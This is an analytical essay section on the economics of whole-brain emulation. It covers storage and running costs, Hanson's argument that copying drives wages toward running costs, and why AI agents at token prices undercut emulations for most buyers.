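Pausing an emulation is cheap because a paused emulation needs storage but no processors. Cloud companies charge roughly $20 per terabyte per month for data that customers can read at once and about $1 for archives, which take hours to retrieve and carry extra fees.

| What the owner stores | Size | Monthly cost, ready to read | Monthly cost, archived |
|---|---|---|---|
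| Full copy, reference case | 2.5 petabytes | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Full copy at 42 bits per synapse | 0.53 petabytes | $11,000 | $530 |
| Synaptic strengths only | 0.4 petabytes | $8,000 | $400 |
| State of the neurons only | 8.6 terabytes | $170 | $9 |
| Full copy, level 5 (upper estimate) | 48 petabytes | $960,000 | $48,000 |

Keeping a full copy of an emulation in readily accessible storage for a month costs about as much as running the emulation for 33 minutes. A careful owner would pay for at least two copies in different places, which would still cost little compared with running it.

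Additional copies of the same person can take much less storage than the first. In the reference case the synapses never change, so two copies differ only in the state of their neurons and the spikes in transit. An owner could store the wiring once and add roughly 8.6 terabytes for each copy. If the emulation learns, the owner must also store each copy's synaptic strengths and any new connections.

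Running copies could share memory in the same way. The reference case leaves most of its chips' bandwidth unused, so about five copies with fixed synapses could run in real time on one set of chips, for about $18,000 an hour each. If each copy learned and kept its own synaptic strengths, ten copies would need about 6.1 petabytes in total, which works out to 7,600 chips and $22,500 an hour per copy.

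### Hanson's economics of copying

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson asked what would happen if people could copy minds into computers before they could build human-level AI. He expected emulations to multiply quickly, wages to fall and total wealth to rise. In his book *The Age of Em*, he develops the idea and imagines training one emulation for a job, then copying it a million times.

The argument depends on the difference between the cost of the first copy and the cost of the next. Somebody has to pay for the scan, the fitting of the model and the training only once. After that, another worker costs only the hardware and energy to run it. The cost of an hour's work is then

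cost per hour = running cost + (scan + fitting + training) / (copies × hours each copy works)

At the price Schons hopes for, a map of a human brain would cost $120 billion. If each copy works 20,000 hours, or about ten years full-time, the map adds $6 million to the cost of each hour worked if there is one copy, $6,000 if there are a thousand and $6 if there are a million. The map could therefore be affordable if there were enough work for a million copies and running them were cheap. In the reference case, a million separate copies would need 31 billion H100s.

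Suppose an emulation earns $50 an hour and costs $10 an hour to run. Owners of emulations then gain $40 an hour from each new copy. As they add copies, more workers compete for the same jobs and the wage falls. Copying stops being profitable when the wage gets close to $10. If hardware then becomes cheaper, copying starts again and the wage falls further.

Human wages can stay above subsistence for generations because raising a worker takes about twenty years and people limit the size of their families. But the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could make chips.

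Human workers who do the same jobs would be offered the same wage. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models two opposing effects of machines on wages. Machines raise wages by making people more productive at the jobs people still do, and lower them by taking over jobs. The first effect dominates while machines are expensive and do only a few jobs. Once machines can do most jobs, the second can dominate, and wages may fall as fast as the price of computers.

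People who owned shares, land or computers could become much richer. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib (2016) that Hanson makes this future sound darker than it is. He said robots would "dominate" people only as much as ordinary workers dominate shareholders. But people who owned nothing and lived on wages would not be in the shareholders' position.

Emulations could live in physical comfort even on wages close to their running cost. Simulating a convincing body and surroundings takes about 500 teraFLOP/s, or half an H100 at peak speed, which costs about $1.50 an hour. For an emulation running on tens of thousands of chips, a pleasant virtual house would add a negligible amount to the cost. But it couldn't afford time off, because every hour of rest would cost as much as an hour of work. If it worked eight hours in every 24, its employer would pay for three hours of running time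 per hour worked.

An employer could avoid most of that by saving the emulation in a rested state, running a copy for one working day, then deleting that copy and starting a new one from the same saved state the next day. This would suit self-contained tasks but not a job that builds on what the worker learned the day before. Many people would also regard the deletion as a death.

### Would wages really fall that far?

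Many people would refuse to be copied into a life of constant work for wages that only cover their running costs. Hanson replies that selection favours those who accept, because emulations that value life even when it is hard or short would make the most copies and soon outnumber the rest. Copies of one willing and capable person could in principle fill a whole occupation. I see no obvious flaw in this argument if the market is free, but it assumes that nobody restricts copying. A law that licensed copies or set a minimum wage for them could keep wages up, if governments enforced it wherever there were large data centres.

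Wages could also stay above cost if there were only a few good scans. The owner of a scan with no close competitor could limit the number of copies and charge more for each. But the higher the price, the more a rival would gain by scanning someone else.

The hardware market could also slow the process. If emulations earned more than they cost to run, their owners would all want more chips at once. Chip rents would rise until factories caught up, and chip owners would collect much of the gain. Something similar happened in 2026, when demand for AI had raised H100 rents 40% by spring, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Hanson's result is therefore better read as a long-run tendency than as a forecast for the first years.

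In a mailing-list debate about corporate uploads, Hanson (2000) assumed that running an emulation would become cheaper than hiring a person while human labour was still valuable, and well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Most of the first emulations would then be corporate projects, and they would have a head start in each line of work. Robert Bradbury objected to the words "will become cheap enough" and asked when that would be. His objection was reasonable if an hour costs $91,000. At the memory price trends in the previous section, a fall of 3.3 orders of magnitude would take about 24 to 49 years.

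The premise also requires that human-level AI hasn't arrived by then. In a talk about his book, Hanson said that AI researchers with at least 20 years of experience typically told him their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in that time, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, getting there would take two to four centuries. This was an informal survey, and the calculation assumes a constant pace. Emulation now looks unlikely to come first, since AI systems already do some of the same paid work as people, while nobody has emulated even a roundworm.

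### The hourly cost of AI

AI companies charge by the token. At an assumed $25 per million output tokens, an agent writing 100 tokens per second continuously would cost $9 an hour. Companies also charge for input, and agents reread documents and their own earlier work, so an hour of heavy use might cost several times as much. Even at $50, an hour would cost about 1,800 times less than in the reference case.

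The comparison should be between finished pieces of work, because an AI agent and a person produce different amounts in an hour. A 2,000-word memo that would take a person four hours is about 3,000 tokens long. With another 50,000 tokens for reasoning and drafts, producing it with an AI agent would cost $1.33.

| Who writes the memo | Cost |
|---|---|
| AI agent, one attempt | $1.33 |
| AI agent, if half of its attempts fail and a person spends 30 minutes checking each | $53 |
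| Person at $50 an hour | $200 |
| Emulation, reference case | $366,000 |

The second row uses an example failure rate, not a measured one. AI agents fail every time at some tasks, and for those the token price is irrelevant. But an employer could still hire a living person to do them for far less than the emulation would cost.

The gap has been growing. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. Kress said token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. The average price weighted by use fell 39% from October to November alone, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), though part of that fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models.

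AI can become cheaper even as chips become more expensive, because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer chip-hours. An emulation has less room for such savings. Packing each synapse into 42 bits would cut the memory it needs about fivefold and lower its cost to roughly $19,000 an hour, but the program would still have to store every synapse, so its cost would rise with chip rents.

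Cheap AI also changes Hanson's calculation. If an AI agent does a job for $9 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay an emulation more for the same result. The cost of the reference case would then have to fall by 4.0 orders of magnitude instead of 3.3, and by more if token prices keep falling.

### Who would still pay for an emulation?

Some people hope that emulations could help make advanced AI safe. A government or company might copy a few trusted experts and have the copies supervise AI systems or do safety research at high speed. At current prices, running a thousand copies in real time for a year would cost about $800 billion. Signal delays would also limit emulations to a few times human speed.

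Timing is a bigger problem than price. The surveyed neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation was 2125, whereas living experts are available now at ordinary wages. The plan would probably need a long, worldwide pause in AI development. Even then, the supervisors would have to be sure that the emulation reasoned and learned as the original person did. A small error in how its synapses change could alter its judgement over weeks, and a short test would miss this.

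Engineers might be able to imitate an emulation more cheaply by recording its responses and training a smaller network to reproduce them, much as they replace a detailed neuron model with a trained one. Recording a thousand subjective hours would cost $91 million. But the network might imitate the person only over minutes or hours, and it would have the same gaps in its memory as a language model trained on a diary.

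AI is least able to replace emulation for people who want a particular person. Even a cheaper and cleverer AI would not continue someone's own life or bring back a dead parent. In the reference case, running an emulation continuously at real speed would cost $800 million a year and archiving it would cost $30,000 a year, so nearly everyone who wanted to be emulated would have a strong reason to stay paused until prices fell.

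Researchers might also pay for a human emulation if it had enough detail to respond correctly. A hundred hours would cost about $9 million, a plausible budget for a large experiment on memory or a psychiatric drug. None of these buyers would need the millions of copies that drive wages down in Hanson's argument.
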